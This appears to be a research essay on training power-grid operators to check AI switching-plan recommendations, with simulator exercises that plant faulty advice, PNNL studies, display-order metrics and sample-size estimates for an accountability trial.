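NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* requires transmission operators to list the real-time tasks on which reliability depends, train their control-room staff for those tasks, and evaluate the training programme every calendar year. These companies must verify at least once that each member of the control-room staff can perform their assigned tasks. If a company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its staff can perform the new or changed task. Companies responsible for the most critical operating limits must also use a simulator or similar technology in emergency training.

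None of these requirements mentions advisory tools. But a company that introduces GridOptions could reasonably list the choice of a switching plan as a changed task and use an accountability exercise to verify that operators can do it. The company could repeat the exercise as part of emergency training.

The company would have to decide what counts as doing the task well. One example of a performance standard in NERC's guidance is bringing line loading back within normal limits, which covers only the outcome. The guidance also allows standards that an instructor can observe but not express as a number, so a company could also require the operator to compare the plan with information from outside the tool before giving the first switching order.

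Verifying this once may not be enough, because people can lose skills that they leave to software. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations). Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the drop. US rules for nuclear plants are stricter than NERC's and require reactor operators to take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year.

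### A simulated shift with planted faults

At the start of the exercise, the instructor tells operators that someone from another company will interview them afterwards about how they reached a few of their decisions. The interviewer will pick the decisions at random and will not ask whether any line overloaded. The instructor also explains that the simulator records what operators do, and that the tool is usually right but can give bad advice or miss a problem.

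Operators then work a three-hour shift. The tool makes 20 recommendations, of which 18 are sound. One of the wrong ones might use an old wind forecast, and the other might rely on a line that live measurements show is out of service. Two further problems develop without any warning from the tool. Operators must be able to find every fault from information available to them, because otherwise their results will depend only on luck.

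Trainers need to plant both kinds of fault because experience with one may not help with the other. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing the failures reduced omission errors but not commission errors. People learned to watch for problems the aid had missed, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

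The timing of the faults also matters. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experiences with it did. An operator who meets a wrong recommendation in the first ten minutes may therefore be suspicious for the rest of the shift. Trainers can vary the order and let most operators see a long run of good advice first.

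During the shift, the simulator records each display an operator opens, each security study they run and each switching order they give, with the times. Instructors also record telephone calls.

The interview comes next, before anyone reveals the faults, to limit the effect of hindsight. The instructor then reveals the faults, and the group reviews the shift, including any sound advice that operators rejected. Trainers can use the recordings to show what was on the screen at each decision.

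The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has already given operators bad information in training. *"Partial Panel" Operator Training* (Dagle, 2006) describes how PNNL altered simulator software after the 2003 blackout to make operators lose track of the state of the grid. According to the Spokane Journal's *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts*, operators worked one simulated shift with faulty instruments or fake signals, received training on cyber threats, and then worked another. Dagle said that operators found faults faster once they knew that information could be bad. Practice from the first shift could explain part of the improvement, and operators' responses still varied widely.

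These exercises did not test accountability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results suggest that the bias can be partly reduced, but a company would need to measure the reduction.

### How PNNL measures what operators look at

*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, April 2026) describes PNNL's training for grid operators in a simulated control room. In earlier sessions with four utilities, a trainer interrupted simulated events to ask operators what had changed, what state the grid was in, and what they expected to happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. Fallon's team concluded that these ratings missed much of the operators' thinking, which was about what to do and what might force them to change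 their plans.

The laboratory's current course lasts 12 hours. Operators first handle a simulated event without guidance, which gives the researchers a baseline. They then have lessons on assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action, along with simulator exercises and debriefs. The course ends with a case study involving several operators. Researchers assess whether operators found all the relevant information, reached the right conclusion and could name the assumptions behind it. Asking about assumptions resembles a process interview. An operator who says "I assumed the forecast in the table was current" has identified what to check next time.

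PNNL also offers training on AI itself. In one exercise, trainees compare cases a program classified correctly with cases it got wrong, to learn where it tends to fail. The exercise would give operators the knowledge the accountable recruiters in *Check the box!* lacked.

The team plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an expert's sequence. Fallon reports no results from this yet, but gives two formulas. The first measures whether operators opened the right displays:

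content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of displays that both the operator and the expert opened, FP the number that only the operator opened, and FN the number that only the expert opened. The second formula measures whether operators opened the shared displays in the right order:

order accuracy = L / K

K is the number of displays the two lists have in common. L is the length of the longest sequence of displays that appears in the same order in both lists, even if other displays come in between.

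Suppose the expert opens the alarm summary, line loadings, wind forecast, voltages and maintenance schedule, in that order. An operator opens the line loadings, alarm summary, market prices and wind forecast. Three displays match, one is extra and two are missing, so content accuracy is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50. The operator reversed the first two shared displays, so the longest sequence in the expert's order has two displays, such as line loadings and wind forecast. Order accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67.

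Each score can mislead by itself. An operator who opens only the alarm summary has perfect order accuracy, because a single display cannot be out of order, but a content accuracy of 0.20. One who opens all five expert displays and five others scores 0.50 for content, the same as the operator who missed the voltages and the maintenance schedule, even though the extra displays may be what exposes a bad plan. The formulas also give the wind forecast no more weight than any other display, even when the planted fault is an old forecast.

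The record shows which displays operators opened but not whether they read them, and it omits telephone calls. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing interview questions than for grading operators. A trainer could ask why an operator never opened the forecast. If the company put the scores in annual appraisals, operators would learn the expert's list and click through it.

### An engineer who distrusted the tool

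PNNL has also studied how someone uses the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), an early prototype that recommends corrective actions when the loss of a line or transformer would push the grid past its limits. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT in seven scenarios on a standard model network, each with and without the tool's advice. They logged every action, measured heart rate to estimate mental effort, and asked about trust after each trial.

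*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with only one participant, a power-system research engineer who had worked for several utilities. He often disregarded ACAT, and his performance with and without it did not differ significantly. In five of the seven scenarios, his trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with at least 3 for the written operating procedures.

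He had good reasons. ACAT often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without disconnecting any. It also identified parts of the network by number, while operators know substations by name. He said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself.

The study therefore provides little evidence about overreliance, but one logged scenario shows why researchers need to record actions as well as checks. With ACAT available, the engineer used the simulator's study mode to find a solution that removed every violation, so a record of his checks alone would have looked excellent. On the live console, however, he left out one of the solution's steps, confident that he did not need it, and some violations remained.

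In another scenario, he took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without it, and ran more checks when he had its advice. His final solution with ACAT changed the grid less, scoring 182 on a measure of intervention compared with 369 without it. But he had already solved that scenario without ACAT, and when he repeated it without the tool he scored 285, so familiarity probably explains part of the gain.

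*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson et al., 2023) reports experiments with operations engineering staff and a recommender of this kind on the same model network. People working with the recommender intervened less than the tool alone would have in 83% of scenarios. Compared with a person working without it, they intervened equally or less in only 57% of scenarios and more in the other 43%.

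### A trial of process and outcome accountability

To decide whether grid operators should answer for how they reach decisions, researchers would need to vary only what operators expect to answer for. In two of its controlled experiments on grid software, PNNL gave one group a new display tool and had a control group make decisions without it.

Researchers could randomly assign operators to three groups. The first would expect an interview about how they reached their decisions, and the second about their results. The third would expect a conversation of the same length about the layout of the displays, with no evaluation of their work. Everyone would receive the same training, work with the same faults and know that the simulator was recording them. This would rule out the interviewer's attention and the recording as explanations for differences between the groups, which some earlier studies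 did not do.

The researchers would measure:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Verification | Share of recommendations compared with outside information |
| Bad advice adopted | Share of wrong recommendations followed |
| Missed problems | Share of unreported problems that the operator did not notice |
| Wrongful overrides | Share of sound recommendations rejected |
| Time | Seconds from recommendation to decision |
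| Persistence | The same measures after six months |

Counting wrongful overrides is essential because people can catch more bad advice simply by doubting all advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In Gan and Gan's model, checkers with depleted skills detect 21.5% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work. If they become willing to flag 20% of sound work, they detect 50.6% of errors with no gain in skill.

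The simulator also makes checking look more worthwhile than it is, because one in ten of the simulated recommendations is wrong and a good tool would be wrong less often. Researchers should therefore use the simulator to estimate how often checks catch bad advice and how often they lead operators to reject good advice, then calculate total errors using the tool's real error rate.

To test whether the checking lasts, researchers could bring operators back each month for a short session in which the tool made no mistakes, and interview them after about one session in four. In a final session at six months, the tool would make mistakes again. Before that session, the researchers could tell half the process group that the interviews had ended. If those operators checked as much as the other half, they had probably learned to ask themselves the interview questions out of habit. If they checked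 less, the company would have to continue the interviews.

The researchers should define success before they start. Operators under process accountability would have to adopt less bad advice than both other groups, without overriding so much good advice that total errors rise. The improvement would also have to last six months.

### How many operators the trial needs

Suppose operators normally verify 50% of recommendations and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). If each person contributes one observation, verified or not verified, the number needed in each group is:

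n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, and 0.6 is the average of the two verification rates. Three groups would need 279 people. If the researchers compared every pair of groups and tightened the significance level to allow for three comparisons, they would need about 125 people per group.

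Few companies have that many operators. Only eight senior operators used GridOptions when Viebahn and colleagues evaluated it.

Twenty decisions by one operator provide less information than 20 decisions by different operators, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, each group needs 93 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m people. With 20 recommendations per person, that is about 32 people per group at a correlation of 0.3 and 49 at 0.5. Adding more recommendations soon makes little difference. At a correlation of 0.3, each group would need 28 people however long the session lasted. Nobody has published this correlation for grid operators, so a small pilot study would have to estimate it.

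A trial large enough to detect an increase in checking may be too small to detect the resulting drop in errors. If operators catch 80% of the wrong advice they check, raising verification from 50% to 70% raises the share of all wrong advice they catch from 40% to 56%. This 16-point difference is harder to detect than the 20-point rise in verification, especially because each operator sees few wrong recommendations. With four wrong recommendations per operator and a correlation of 0.3 among each operator's responses, the trial would need about 73 people in each of three groups, or 219 in total.

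Several utilities would have to pool their operators to reach that number. PNNL attracts utilities by offering credit hours towards NERC certification, and four took part in its earlier training. Researchers should split each utility's operators across all three groups. If one utility supplied the whole process group and another the whole outcome group, any difference between the groups might come from the utilities' training or culture.

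A shared model network would let everyone work on the same problems, though operators would need time to learn it. The engineer in the ACAT study became faster as he learned the network. Companies also arrange their displays differently, so the expert baseline might have to list kinds of information, such as voltage or power flow, instead of particular screens.

Operators in one control room will probably tell each other what the interviewer asked, which could lead the comparison group to expect the same questions. Assigning whole shifts to a group would reduce this, but colleagues on a shift tend to share habits, so each person would add less information. With shifts of five and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues, each group would need about 131 people instead of 93.
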